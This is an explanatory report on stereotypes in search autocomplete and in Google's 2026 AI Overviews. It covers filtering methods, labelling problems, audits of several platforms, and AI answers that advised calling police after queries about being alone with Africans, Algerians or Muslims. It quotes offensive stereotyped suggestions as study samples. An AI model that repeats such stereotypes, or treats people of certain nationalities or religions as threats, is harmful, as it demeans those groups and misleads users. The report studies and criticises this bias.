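A grammar, a set of rules for combining words, can block "scum" in "[name] is scum" or "why is [name] such scum" while still allowing searches about pond scum. Software first recognises the person's name, then checks whether the rest of the query fits a blocked pattern. Because popular queries are short, a modest number of patterns can cover the most common insults with few mistakes. But longer or unusual phrasings get through, and someone has to keep adding rules.

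A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of written rules. Hazen and colleagues cite research in which classifiers caught more problematic queries than grammars did, but also flagged more harmless ones. Classifiers can also become outdated. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* describes a Yahoo model trained on about 300,000 abusive comments. It scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but did worse over time as abusive language changed.

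Mistakes about harmless queries add up because most queries are harmless. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is biased, and a classifier catches 95% of the biased candidates but also flags 1% of the others. Out of a million candidates, it will correctly suppress 950 and wrongly suppress 9,990, so more than nine in ten of the suppressed candidates will be harmless. The developer can make the classifier less likely to flag candidates, but then it will miss more of the biased ones.

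Some of these false suppressions are hard to avoid without outside knowledge. "Stupid girl jennifer nettles" looks like an insult to the singer Jennifer Nettles, but "Stupid Girl" is one of her songs. Someone who searches for "prince william trash" probably wants rubbish collection in Prince William County, Virginia. Hazen and colleagues suggest checking such queries against a database of known works and businesses. Google's exemption for offensive song titles also depends on its systems recognising the title.

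All three kinds of filter have trouble with "girls should play softball", which contains no offensive word and resembles no insult. Hazen and colleagues compare it with "girls should play baseball". Because boys have historically played baseball, the softball suggestion can subtly reinforce the idea that girls should not, while the baseball suggestion can encourage girls to ignore that idea. Recognizing the difference requires knowledge of the two sports and who has played them. In 2020, Hazen and colleagues considered this an open problem because common machine learning methods captured which words tend to occur together but often missed their social meaning.

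Haak and Schaer add that methods for finding bias in longer texts do not work on suggestions, which are too short and provide too little context. They think that search engines or users catch most vulgar and toxic suggestions, and that it is a bigger problem when the topics suggested for one group differ from those suggested for another.

### Suppressing every suggestion for a prefix

Removing bad suggestions one by one works poorly when a prefix has many of them. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of biased queries and 20 of the top candidates for a prefix are biased. On average, one will get through. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

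Hazen and colleagues describe a remedy called the N-strike rule. If the filters find N or more problematic queries near the top of the candidate list, the search engine shows no suggestions for that prefix. Hazen and colleagues do not give a value for N. The invented list below shows how the rule works for "immigrants are" if N is three and the engine checks the top seven candidates.

| Position | Candidate | Filter's decision |
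|---|---|---|
| 1 | immigrants are criminals | Problematic |
| 2 | immigrants are lazy | Problematic |
| 3 | immigrants are essential workers | Harmless |
| 4 | immigrants are dirty | Problematic |
| 5 | immigrants are eligible for medicare | Harmless |
| 6 | immigrants are taking over | Harmless (a mistake) |
| 7 | immigrants are entrepreneurs | Harmless |

Without the rule, the engine would remove the three queries marked as problematic and show the other four, and "Immigrants are taking over" would rise from sixth place to third. With the rule, those three queries cause the engine to hide the whole list. This blocks the suggestion that the filter missed, but it also blocks the one about Medicare, which an immigrant might need.

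The rule has a gap if the engine applies it to each prefix separately. Once the user types a "t" after "immigrants are", the three flagged candidates no longer match. "Immigrants are taking over" still matches, and it can appear because no flagged candidates remain in the list. The rule also doesn't help with prefixes such as "girls should play", where the filters may not flag any of the stereotypes.

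Hazen and colleagues report that in 2020 neither Google nor Bing suggested anything for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". Nobody outside the companies can tell which mechanism produced an empty list. In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) still found negative suggestions across all the social groups they studied.

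If the engine shows whatever is left after filtering, the list can look biased in the opposite direction. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a polarising public figure whose most popular completions include "is a liar", "is evil" and "is a moron". Once the filter removes these, the list begins with "is back", "is right" and "is awesome". The same effect could explain Google's flattering suggestions about Hillary Clinton in 2016, which Epstein took as a sign of political favouritism. To avoid this, Hazen and colleagues propose showing only neutral queries, without praise or insults.

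### When people disagree about the labels

A classifier is trained to recognise problematic suggestions from examples that people have labelled. Olteanu and colleagues, who experimented with queries from real search logs on both common and very rare topics, were concerned that the usual ways of labelling data overlook suggestions that become problematic only because of what the searcher has typed. For example, someone who sees "what does the bible say about abortion" on its own will probably label it harmless. Hazen and colleagues point out that it may be unwelcome to a person who has typed only "what does the", since those words have nothing to do with a controversial topic.

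Labelling each query together with its prefix would help, but it multiplies the work. A query of 30 characters has up to 29 shorter prefixes, and the same suggestion may be reasonable after 20 characters but not after six. If the other suggestions in the list matter too, there are far too many combinations for people to label.

Disagreement among labellers causes a different problem. Companies often pay several people to label each query and accept the majority's answer. Suppose a suggestion stereotypes a group that makes up 10% of the labellers, and that everyone in the group objects to it, but only 10% of the other labellers do. Then 19% of all labellers object. If five labellers chosen at random vote, at least three will object only about 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the suggestion enters the training data as harmless, and the classifier learns to let similar ones through.

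Hazen and colleagues question whether a majority is the right standard, because a small minority may justifiably find a suggestion highly problematic even when most users accept it. One alternative is to suppress anything that as few as a fifth of labellers object to. But people also object for bad reasons. Someone with strong views against homosexuality may find "[name] is gay" far more offensive than a gay person would. Adding labellers can't settle whose objections should count, so the company has to decide.

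Labellers' opinions of individuals also affect the labels. Most people would consider "[politician's name] is corrupt" derogatory, but a labeller who dislikes the politician may think it a fair description. Replacing the name with a placeholder removes this bias, but it also hides information that is sometimes essential. For example, linking someone's name with "serial killer" is defamatory unless the person is one.

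### Language models as filters

Lack of knowledge is less of an obstacle now than in 2020. Current language models can explain why "girls should play softball" might reinforce a stereotype and compare it with the baseball version. A project described on the blog snurb.info used language models to label the topics, political stances and possible bias of about 47,000 unique suggestions about 352 US politicians, collected from Google and Bing. Bias was difficult to label because it can be implicit in a query.

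Speed is also less of a problem than it may seem. *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an autocomplete system built for app searches at Apple. A large language model writes suggestions for common prefixes in advance, and a smaller one handles the rest in about a tenth of a second. A web search engine could check its suggestions in the same way. "Women should" is surely a common enough prefix for a slower, more thorough model to check all of its suggestions in advance.

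Apple's system also uses a safety classifier, trained on labels from people who followed the company's policy. It counts a list as unsafe if it flags even one suggestion. Yuan and colleagues tested several versions on 50,000 prefixes from real users and weighted the results by how often people typed each prefix:

| Source of suggestions | Prefixes with any suggestions | Prefixes with an unsafe list |
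|---|---|---|
| Search log, with a trained ranking model | 84.6% | 0.37% |
| Search log, plus an older text generator to fill gaps | 97.7% | 0.79% |
| Large language model before safety was part of its training goal | 93.8% | 1.01% |
| The same model afterwards | 93.0% | 0.65% |

Training reduced the language model's unsafe lists by about a third, but the model still produced more of them than the older system based on the log. Part of the gap is because the older system offers no suggestions for many prefixes, and an empty list can't be unsafe. Among prefixes that did get suggestions, about 0.44% of the older system's lists were unsafe, compared with about 0.70% of the trained model's.

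The same classifier guided the training and measured safety, so these figures miss any bias it fails to detect. If it labels "girls should play softball" safe, the model gets no penalty for suggesting it, and the suggestion isn't counted as unsafe in the results. The unsafe rate could fall to zero while the stereotypes remained. "Unsafe" also covers everything that Apple's policy for app searches forbids, so the table does not show how much of the problem was sexism or racism.

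### A measure of success that rewards biased suggestions

Filters have so much to catch partly because developers design the ranking system to predict what people search for. If a test log contains a search for "are Jews evil", a system evaluated by mean reciprocal rank gets full marks for that case if it suggests the query first, and zero if it leaves it out. If two systems are otherwise equal, the developer will choose the one that better predicts racist searches.

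Training a ranking model on the log has the same effect. One team therefore trains the system to put popular stereotypes near the top while another tries to filter them out. Any that the filter misses appear where people are most likely to see them.

Developers can also improve the score without checking the new suggestions themselves. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes a way to complete rare prefixes by adding popular endings to what the user has typed. This significantly raised the mean reciprocal rank for rare and unseen prefixes, but nobody had measured how often the suggestions were meaningless, or how showing them affected users.

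Hazen and colleagues ask whether a search engine should show a suggestion that is both problematic and exactly what the user wants. Their example is a user who believes that garlic cures cancer and types "garlic". They leave the question open, but a developer who judges a system only by how well it predicts logged searches is in effect choosing to show such suggestions.

Apple's system shows that developers can use a broader measure. Yuan and colleagues score each list on six qualities, including relevance, safety and engagement (how likely people are to act on the suggestions), and train the model to prefer lists with a higher weighted total. The total drops to zero if the list is in the wrong format, but an unsafe list only loses the points for safety. With equal weights, an unsafe list that scores 0 for safety and 0.85 for each of the other five qualities gets 4.25 points, so the model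 would learn to prefer it to a safe list that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for each of the others, which gets 4.0. Yuan and colleagues reduce this risk by removing unsafe examples from the training data, and a larger weight for safety would reduce it further.

Their results also show that people do not always act on the suggestions they judge to be best. Adding engagement to the training goal improved the large model's engagement results, but human raters comparing whole lists had a weaker preference for the new system over the old one. Their average preference fell from 0.69 to 0.40, where 1 means a slight preference. In this case, rewarding engagement hardly changed the share of unsafe lists.

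Prediction and moderation can be separate jobs, which is the best objection to blaming the measure. A search engine can predict queries as accurately as possible and still show nothing offensive if its filters are good enough. A better measure would still need a filter, because something has to recognise a biased suggestion before the developer can penalise it. Changing the measure would therefore help most with insults that people already know how to label, and much less with stereotypes like the one about softball.

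### How much the other explanations account for

Filters miss many biased suggestions because the queries are rare. Moderators are unlikely to have labelled a query that few people make, and a small group of users can dominate the suggestions for a rare prefix. Some topics also have few reliable web pages, so users who select a bad suggestion may find nothing to correct it. But the best-known biased suggestions appeared under short prefixes such as "women should" and "are jews", which were easy to test.

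The popularity of searches can also change faster than moderators can react. Hazen and colleagues compared searches about the Democratic politician Maxine Waters and the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson over 18 months. When either was in the news for something negative, derogatory searches often outnumbered neutral ones. On a search engine that ranks suggestions by recent popularity, such a burst can put an insult among them. The same could happen to an ethnic or religious group after a terrorist attack.

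Cultural blind spots explain suggestions like "black and tan", but hardly "women should be slaves", which any English-speaking moderator would understand. Deliberate manipulation also plays some part. A study that Hazen and colleagues cite found signs of it in about 0.5% of suggestions for 14 million common prefixes, but it looked at businesses promoting themselves rather than attacks on social groups.

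Companies also have reasons to fear blocking too much. Critics have called the removal of suggestions censorship, and some politicians have accused search engines of hiding negative information about their opponents. The companies reply that people can still search for whatever they like. Some offensive-looking suggestions are also worth keeping. "Was woodrow wilson a racist" is a reasonable historical question, and when a politician insults a whole group, people may need the offensive words to find the news story. A company might hesitate to block "immigrants steal jobs" because it could see the phrase as part of a political debate, but that is a weak reason to keep "are Jews evil".

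That suggestion also fits one of the simplest templates, "are [group] [insult]", which software could probably have recognised in 2016. The filters probably missed it because nobody had added the pattern to them or checked that they worked for religious groups. Hazen and colleagues note that earlier work on moderation had concentrated on profane, racist and sexist content and often overlooked subtle stereotypes, so it offered engineers little help with suggestions like "girls should play softball".

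## Audits of what filtered search engines still suggest

Outsiders can test how well such filters work by entering chosen prefixes and recording the suggestions. Researchers who did this in 2022 and 2023 found that Google showed no suggestions for many prefixes about sexual orientation or religion, but still showed derogatory suggestions for prefixes about women, men and age groups.

### How Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo treat different groups

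Leidinger and Rogers (2023) made the main comparison of search engines in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* They entered the prefix "why are [group] so" into Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for roughly 150 groups, using a template from *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*. As they explained in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), they combined two existing lists of groups, removed slang names, and rearranged the categories to match the protected groups in Google's 2018 policy, so their audit also roughly tests whether Google applies that policy evenly.

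Leidinger and Rogers counted two results as possible signs of moderation, according to Liu and colleagues, who later adopted their definition: an empty list, and suggestions that departed from the prefix, for example by asking about a different group. Leidinger and Rogers also examined the content of the suggestions and whether their sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. Sentiment alone would be misleading, because an engine that hides everything about a group leaves no suggestions to score.

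All three engines together moderated suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and ethnic groups heavily, and those about age and gender much less. The less moderated categories contained negative and derogatory stereotypes. In slides for a workshop in November 2023, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*, Leidinger and Rogers gave an example of what remained on each engine:

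| Search engine | Moderation | Examples of remaining suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The most, but less for gender | why are women so sensitive; … controlling |
| DuckDuckGo | Strong, often with no suggestions at all, but less for age and gender | why are men so shallow; … self-absorbed |
| Yahoo | The least, with stereotypes in most categories | why are Jews so cheap; … rich |

Yahoo also did worst, by a wide margin, in an audit with a different aim, AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*.

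Google has not explained why it moderates gender less. Its 2018 policy named gender and age alongside religion and sexual orientation, but not political groups, which are heavily moderated, so the written rules explain neither pattern. In an interview that Hendrix and Rand (2023) published in *Choosing Our Words Carefully*, Leidinger described a "hierarchy of concern". She thought that unequal power between men and women makes it harder to decide what to remove, but said that Google's choices don't follow power or marginalisation in general. For example, Google suggested only "friendly" for "why are Americans so" and, as she recalled, nothing for Italians and British people.

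Google's filters probably respond more to which group is named than to how the suggestion describes it. "Cheap" and "rich" are no ruder as words than "sensitive" and "controlling", so a filter that checked only the adjectives would be unlikely to treat them differently. A company can put "Jews" or "lesbians" on a list of sensitive names and lose relatively few suggestions, but doing the same with "women" would remove a great many ordinary queries about clothes, health and sport. This is an inference, and it doesn't fully excuse the gap, because Google could suppress "why are women so" without affecting those queries.

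Rogers found a similar pattern in his tests. Google heavily moderated suggestions about religion, ethnicity and sexuality, though with gaps, but did not moderate stereotypes about gendered professions and old age. Roy and Ayalon had already warned in *Age and Gender Stereotypes Reflected in Google's Autocomplete Function* (2020) that autocomplete suggestions could spread harmful stereotypes about older adults. Rogers also found that Google moderated English more than southern European and Balkan languages.

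### Google and Baidu

In November 2023, Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Google and on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine. They used 146 groups and left out some, such as "frat boys", that have no direct Chinese equivalent.

Google made no suggestions for any of the seven sexual orientations. It made suggestions for about half of the 47 nationalities and only nine of the 30 ethnic and racial groups. Baidu made suggestions for every nationality and five of the seven sexual orientations, but none of its suggestions for those five orientations completed the question as asked. For instance, typing the Chinese for "why are bisexual people so" produced "Why can't we talk about bisexuality?"

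Liu and colleagues classed 53% of Google's 734 suggestions and 41% of Baidu's 1,659 as inconsistent with the prefix. Someone asking about schoolgirls, for example, might get a question about depressed teenagers. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the engines did this deliberately, to steer people away from sensitive groups, or had found too few matching searches.

GPT-4, a language model, then labelled the sentiment of the suggestions that completed the question. More than half were negative on both engines in every category that could be scored, except for nationalities on Google. Age and gender had the highest rates of negative suggestions. Google's suggestions described "females" as emotional, materialistic and immature, and millennials as soft and lonely. Google suggested nothing for "Asian kids", but "Asian parents" was among the three groups with the most suggestions, including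 "controlling" and "harsh".

The differences between categories are more informative than the overall share of negative suggestions, because the form of the question probably accounts for some of the negativity, as in Baker and Potts's study. Liu and colleagues did not report a comparison with a neutral word such as "people", which would have shown how much.

### YouTube and TikTok

Much less research covers the search boxes of video sites. In *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025) analysed suggestions they had collected in July and August 2023. Google owns YouTube but has not said how far the two sites share autocomplete data or algorithms. The researchers combined terms for white, black, Asian and Hispanic people with verbs such as "is", "can" and "should" to make 84 prefixes for each group. They used a private browser window, connected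 through five American states, and repeated the collection three times. After removing duplicates and suggestions that were not about people, they had 241 left.

| Group | Prefixes with no relevant suggestion (of 84) | Different suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | 99 |
| Black | 49 | 95 |
| Asian | 67 | 37 |
| Hispanic | 77 | 10 |

Suggestions about white people and black people were almost equal in number but covered different subjects. Ha and colleagues sorted 217 of the suggestions by theme. All six about personal hygiene concerned black people, as did all four about money and nine of the 11 about aggression. One was "run like a black man is chasing you".

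The themes are debatable. "How often should a black man wash his hair" falls under hygiene, but Ha and colleagues acknowledge that black people may well have made such searches to learn how to care for textured hair. They still saw a possible stereotype, because YouTube suggested such questions for no other group. A suggestion can also mislead people about the video it leads to. "Black woman can't buy a dress" looks like a claim about poverty, but the top result showed a shop treating a black customer worse than a white one. People who read the suggestion without selecting it would not learn this.

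In Finland, the fact-checking service Faktabaari and the company CheckFirst studied TikTok before the 2024 European Parliament election and found toxic language about women and minorities in its search suggestions. According to CheckFirst's *The TikTok effect*, a search for former prime minister Sanna Marin brought up sexualised content, while suggestions for Green politician Pekka Haavisto referred to child abduction. *TikTok ‘promoted misogyny and negative stereotypes’ in run-up to EU elections* (Thomas, 2024) reports that suggestions about certain male and female politicians were almost exclusively negative.

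These suggestions may not reflect what many people search for. CheckFirst's chief executive, Guillaume Kuster, said that TikTok takes some suggestions from hashtags, and that even rarely used hashtags can become suggestions. Someone could therefore promote a slur by automatically posting videos tagged with it, without ever searching for it.

*Analysing Tiktok's "Others Searched For" Feature* (2024), a German audit by AI Forensics, covers 254 suggestions about nine political parties over four weeks. The feature is related to autocomplete, but it proposes further searches instead of completing what the user is typing. About 20 of the suggestions (8%), including "califat in Germany", contained possible dog whistles, which are phrases with a coded meaning for people who share a prejudice. Many suggestions read like clickbait, and the researchers thought TikTok chose them to attract engagement,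 not for their relevance.

ISD's *Recommending Hate* (2025) is more recent but concerns the videos in TikTok's search results. Its researchers judged that 197 of the videos, almost two thirds, perpetuated harmful stereotypes. Filtering only the suggestions would leave those videos in the results.

### Toys for boys and toys for girls

Suggestions such as "cars for boys", repeated across hundreds of products, can lead children and parents to think that certain toys belong to one sex. Nobody would report a single one as offensive, and shops have an obvious reason to show them. Raj and Ekstrand (2022), in *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess*, looked for such suggestions on the shopping sites Amazon and Target. They listed toys that earlier research and campaigns had identified as stereotypically for boys, stereotypically for girls, or neutral. They entered each toy without mentioning a gender,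 which produced 334 sets of suggestions, and counted how often these added "boy" or "girl".

Raj and Ekstrand compared the sites' associations with the documented stereotypes using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If a site links 30 toys with boys, the documented list has 60, and 20 are on both, the similarity is 20/70, or about 0.29. They then shuffled the gender labels at random many times to estimate the similarity expected by chance. Both sites matched the stereotypes more closely than chance would explain (p < 0.00001), and the two differed significantly, with Amazon more likely to add a gender.

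Target had already stopped sorting its toys by gender, so the result suggests that a category can remain in a shop's search suggestions after the shop has removed it from its shelves. This may be because customers keep typing "for boys" and "for girls", but Raj and Ekstrand had no access to the search logs.

Accepting a gendered suggestion can also change which products a shopper sees. When Raj and Ekstrand searched for "sports for boys", the words that appeared only in those results included "football", "archery" and "boxing". For "sports for girls", they included "bra", "headband" and "strappy". If a parent accepts a gendered suggestion, the site may record the choice as demand for gendered toys, even if the parent only wanted to save typing.

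### Suggestion trees for German politicians

Differences between politicians are harder to detect, because one list of ten suggestions is too short to show a pattern. Haak and Schaer therefore collected trees of Google's suggestions for 55 leading German politicians, 35 of them men. They entered each politician's name, first by itself and then followed by each letter of the alphabet, which could produce 270 suggestions at the first level. They then entered each suggestion as a new query and repeated the process down to eight levels. One branch ran from "annalena baerbock address" to "annalena baerbock address private" and then "annalena baerbock address private potsdam".

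Haak and Schaer collected 21,407 suggestions over two days in February 2022. They removed chains of suggestions that no longer concerned the politician, such as one that began with the minister Volker Wissing's name and led to a place called Wissing. After this and other cleaning, 7,919 different suggestions remained. Software grouped these by meaning into politics, places and personal matters, such as "divorce wife" and "hair dresser". Haak and Schaer then compared each topic's share of the suggestions for male and female politicians.

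Female politicians had a larger share of political suggestions than male politicians and a smaller share that named places. The share of personal suggestions was about the same for both. Gender accounted for only 7.4% of the variation between politicians in the political share and 9.6% in the share for places.

Even these small effects are uncertain. Their p-values were 0.045 and 0.022, below the usual limit of 0.05. But Haak and Schaer compared men and women on four measures (the three topics and the total number of suggestions), and a common correction for four comparisons lowers the limit to 0.0125, which neither result meets. The gender analysis also did not account for political office, although current ministers had more political suggestions than the others. If more of the women than of the men were current ministers, office could explain part of the difference.

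Earlier studies, including Haak and Schaer's own, found the opposite, that women had fewer political suggestions, but they looked only at the first list for each name. Haak and Schaer suggest that either their methods work poorly on such short texts or the first list really differs from the rarer suggestions further down. If the second explanation is right, the earlier studies better describe what most users see, since few people work through eight levels of suggestions. A company that checked all eight levels could conclude that its suggestions had no bias against women even though the most visible ones did.

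### What audits can't show

None of the audits measures how many people see a biased suggestion. Researchers might find biased suggestions for ten of the 100 prefixes they test, but those ten could account for 60% of the times people type any of the 100, or for only 1%. Apple's researchers could weight their results by how often people typed each prefix because they had the company's data. Outsiders have to count "why are women so" and "why are pansexual people so" equally.

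An audit's results can also depend heavily on how its queries are worded. Liu and colleagues asked Baidu the same question in formal and conversational wording. Each version returned nearly 1,180 suggestions, but only 579 appeared in both sets. An engine could therefore pass an audit with one wording and do badly with the other.

Location made less difference where researchers checked it. Baidu gave the same suggestions to connections from China, Italy and Singapore. On YouTube, Ha and colleagues compared New Jersey with four other states and found 87% to 97% agreement. The audits' omission of personal history is a bigger gap. Auditors usually simulate an anonymous user so that their own searches don't affect the test, but YouTube uses people's viewing history in its suggestions. Someone who often watches racist videos might get much worse suggestions than those in the audit.

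An empty list of suggestions is hard to interpret because it can result from blocking, low search volume or a slow response. A writer for Slate (2013) tested 110 sex-related words on Google and Bing and took a lack of suggestions to mean that the company had probably blocked the word. But Baidu had no suggestions for "boomers" or "hipsters", most likely because few people in China search for them. In AlgorithmWatch's audit, Bing responded so slowly that some suggestions may never have reached the browser, which could have made Bing look cleaner than it was. When the comparison was limited to the 762 queries that did get a suggestion, Bing offered more slander than Google.

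Auditors could check search volumes to help determine why autocomplete shows nothing for a prefix. If Google Trends shows many searches that begin with that prefix, a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason. For small groups, Trends may have too little data to help.

The audits also cover only what search engines suggested when the data was collected. The audits of Google's web search used data from 2023 or earlier, before Google announced its new search box in 2026, so the gaps they found may have closed or moved since.

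### Does silence protect a group?

Researchers have interpreted missing suggestions in opposite ways. Leidinger and Rogers treated an empty list as a possible sign of moderation, which protects a group from stereotypes. Ha and colleagues found that YouTube gave no relevant suggestions for 77 of the 84 Hispanic prefixes, and interpreted this as under-representation of a minority. They also offered a less worrying explanation, that people may search for "Latino" or "Mexican" more often than "Hispanic".

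The case for showing no suggestions is strongest where reading a stereotype is itself harmful. An empty list prevents that exposure and interrupts the feedback loop. In her interview with Hendrix and Rand, Leidinger described an experiment in which people who had read stereotypical completions changed their ratings of the suitability of applicants of a particular gender. She didn't give the size of the effect, but the finding is more relevant here than Epstein's experiments on voting.

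However, members of the group lose help with their own searches. They have to type more than others for the same result and may miss a useful question they hadn't thought of. A blank list can also look like a judgement that the group's name is indecent. Jhaver found that people's ideas about how moderation works affect how much they trust a search engine.

How much users lose when a search engine shows no suggestions depends mainly on the prefix. Few useful questions begin "why are gay people so", and most people who type it lose little if nothing appears. "Can a black woman", however, could lead to a question about hair or sunscreen as easily as to an insult. The best policy is probably to show no suggestions for narrow prefixes that mostly attract insults and to filter individual suggestions for broader ones, even though some stereotypes will then get through.

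The audits can't show how well companies balance removing bad suggestions against keeping good ones, because they record the bad suggestions that remain but not the good ones that the filters removed.

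## Google's AI-generated answers about religion and nationality in 2026

The audits record what a search engine suggests before anyone searches. Once someone submits a query, Google may also show an answer written by a language model above the links. In August 2026 people noticed that some of these answers changed from friendly advice to warnings when they swapped one nationality or religion for another in the query.

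The warnings were answers, not autocomplete suggestions. The testers chose the whole query themselves, so the bias was in what Google returned rather than in what it suggested they search for. Google shows AI-generated answers in two places. AI Overviews summarise web pages above the search results, while AI Mode is a conversational version of search that accepts follow-up questions. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, users have to click to enter AI Mode but can't turn AI Overviews off.

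### Who found the warnings

The technology site Futurism published the first press report, Tangermann and Christian's *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026), on 20 August. Tangermann and Christian credit a Reddit user with the discovery. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the overview included advice for anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services. It also included a statement that being alone with someone is a concern only if the user feels threatened, followed by a recommendation to leave the area. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reports that the same query about a Briton produced advice to make a cup of tea.

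That evening Bhaskar Mitra, who led the 2014 study of how people click on Bing's suggestions, saw an Instagram post about "am alone with a muslim" and got a similar warning when he tried the query himself. He reports in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (Mitra, 2026) that replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not seem to produce one. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots in which the answer about a Muslim mentioned calling 911, while the answer about an Israeli described "an individual, just like anyone else".

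The story reached France on 23 August through a video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, quotes the overview's answers about an Italian and an Algerian. The first advised the user to enjoy the Italian charm but trust their intuition if they felt unsafe. The second gave police numbers in its second sentence. Both answers mentioned safety, but only the one about an Algerian made it the main subject. Sébastien A. (2026), in *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police*, reports the same problem in AI Mode, which described a friendly meeting with a Spaniard but displayed emergency numbers for a Moroccan.

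The Italian fact-checking site Facta ran one of the broadest tests, covering about 45 nationalities. Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports that Google's AI gave the same warning for five of them, along with the numbers for the emergency services and a helpline on violence and stalking. Facta had worded these queries as if a woman alone with a man were writing, and Italian grammar marks the speaker's sex. When Facta reversed the sexes, only the query about an Albanian woman produced a warning.

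| Test | Language and date | Drew a warning | Drew no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann and Christian | English, by 20 August | African, Indian | (British, in Hajdari's account) |
| Mitra | English, 20 August | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Alicia C'est Tout | French, by 23 August | Algerian | Italian |
| Capoccia, nationalities | Italian, 26–27 August | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian | The other 40 or so, including Indian, Chinese and German |
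| Capoccia, religion and colour | Italian, 26–27 August | Christian, white | Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu, Black |

### How much of the pattern was chance

The last row contradicts Mitra's result. Users on X had also posted warnings about Christians and white people in English and French, to rebut the charge of racism. Google similarly defended itself by saying that results "can vary a lot from search to search" and that the warnings were not unique to any one group.

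Mitra thinks the answers almost certainly differed by location, time and user. He adds that Google may be sampling, which means drawing at random from the replies a model could give instead of always using the most likely one. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of giving a warning in reply to the query about an Algerian and a 45% chance for the one about an Italian, and otherwise gives friendly advice. If the system always uses the most likely reply, it will warn everyone about Algerians and nobody about Italians. If it samples, about 30% of people who try both queries once will get a warning only for the Algerian, and about 20% will get one only for the Italian. The rest will get the same kind of answer to both.

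A pair of screenshots is therefore poor evidence of how strongly a model leans. Two screenshots can make a small lean look absolute, and when thousands of people try the query, they will find examples in both directions even if the lean is real.

Facta's results for nationality are harder to attribute to chance. Suppose 15 of its 45 nationalities are ones that Italians often associate with crime or conflict. If the five warnings had fallen at random, the chance of all five landing among those 15 would be about 1 in 400. The number 15 is a guess, and choosing the category after seeing the results makes the result look less likely than it is. Still, Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) describes a test by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in which Indian, Colombian and South African men drew warnings, which also doesn't look like an even spread. Among the exceptions, Hajdari cites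 HuffPost's finding that, for a Haitian, the answer was that nationality made no difference.

The results for religion and colour are less clear. By the time Facta ran its test, Google may have corrected the answers about Muslims that had caused the outcry, but not those about Christians. Or Google may have trained the model to be more cautious about groups that are common targets of prejudice. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the test can't distinguish between them.

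### What Google changed

Google acknowledged on 20 August that the results were "not what they should be" and promised improvements. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, the company also told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. The answers to queries about nationality became neutral after Futurism contacted Google, but asking about someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning.

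Google corrected the answers unevenly. HuffPost found on 26 August that its prompts no longer gave the same results, but Facta was still getting warnings in Italian about Moroccans and Albanians that day and the next. Rogers had found the same weakness in autocomplete, which Google moderated more thoroughly in English than in southern European languages. Google acted on both the AI answers and autocomplete after publicity, but close variants of the exposed queries still produced such results.

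Publicity affects AI answers differently from autocomplete. Searches prompted by the UN Women posters could raise the search counts for the sentences the campaign condemned, whereas journalists who write about a bad AI answer add pages to the web that explain what was wrong with it. Islam Channel reports that Google's later answer about Muslims called being alone with a Muslim "completely normal, safe" and mentioned the controversy. The overview was apparently drawing on coverage of the earlier bad answer, so some of the improvement may have come from those articles and not from anything Google did.

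### Where the bias comes from

The safety flag explains why a warning appeared, but both queries contain "alone", so the flag doesn't explain why the warning appeared for an African and not for a Briton. Unless the flag went off at random, something else in the system was responding to the nationality.

AI Overviews sometimes respond to a search as if it were a message. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, describes a user who searched for the phrase "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that seemed flirtatious. An older search engine would have looked for pages containing the words "alone with a Muslim", but a system that treats them as a message has to infer why the person wrote them, and that inference may rely on a stereotype.

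The guess most likely comes from the model's training text. Language models learn from news archives, forums and social media, which are skewed towards what people think is worth publishing. Someone who spends an uneventful evening with an Algerian neighbour doesn't write about it, but a newspaper may report an assault and give the attacker's nationality. Query logs have a different skew, towards what people wonder about.

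Saliou's comparison supports this explanation. She tried similar prompts on Google's standalone chatbot, Gemini, and on OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones, to varying degrees, and presented Roma people as dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic don't use Google's safety flag, so the flag can't be the whole cause. But the prompts differed slightly. Gemini responded to the bare statement, while Hajdari notes that the other two needed a direct question, which may have invited advice about risk.

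The pages the system retrieves when someone searches are another possible source. In July 2026 people compared the overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a black doctor. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), Google replied that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages" and that Gemini on its own did not give the same response. If that is right, the difference in that case came from the pages rather than the model.

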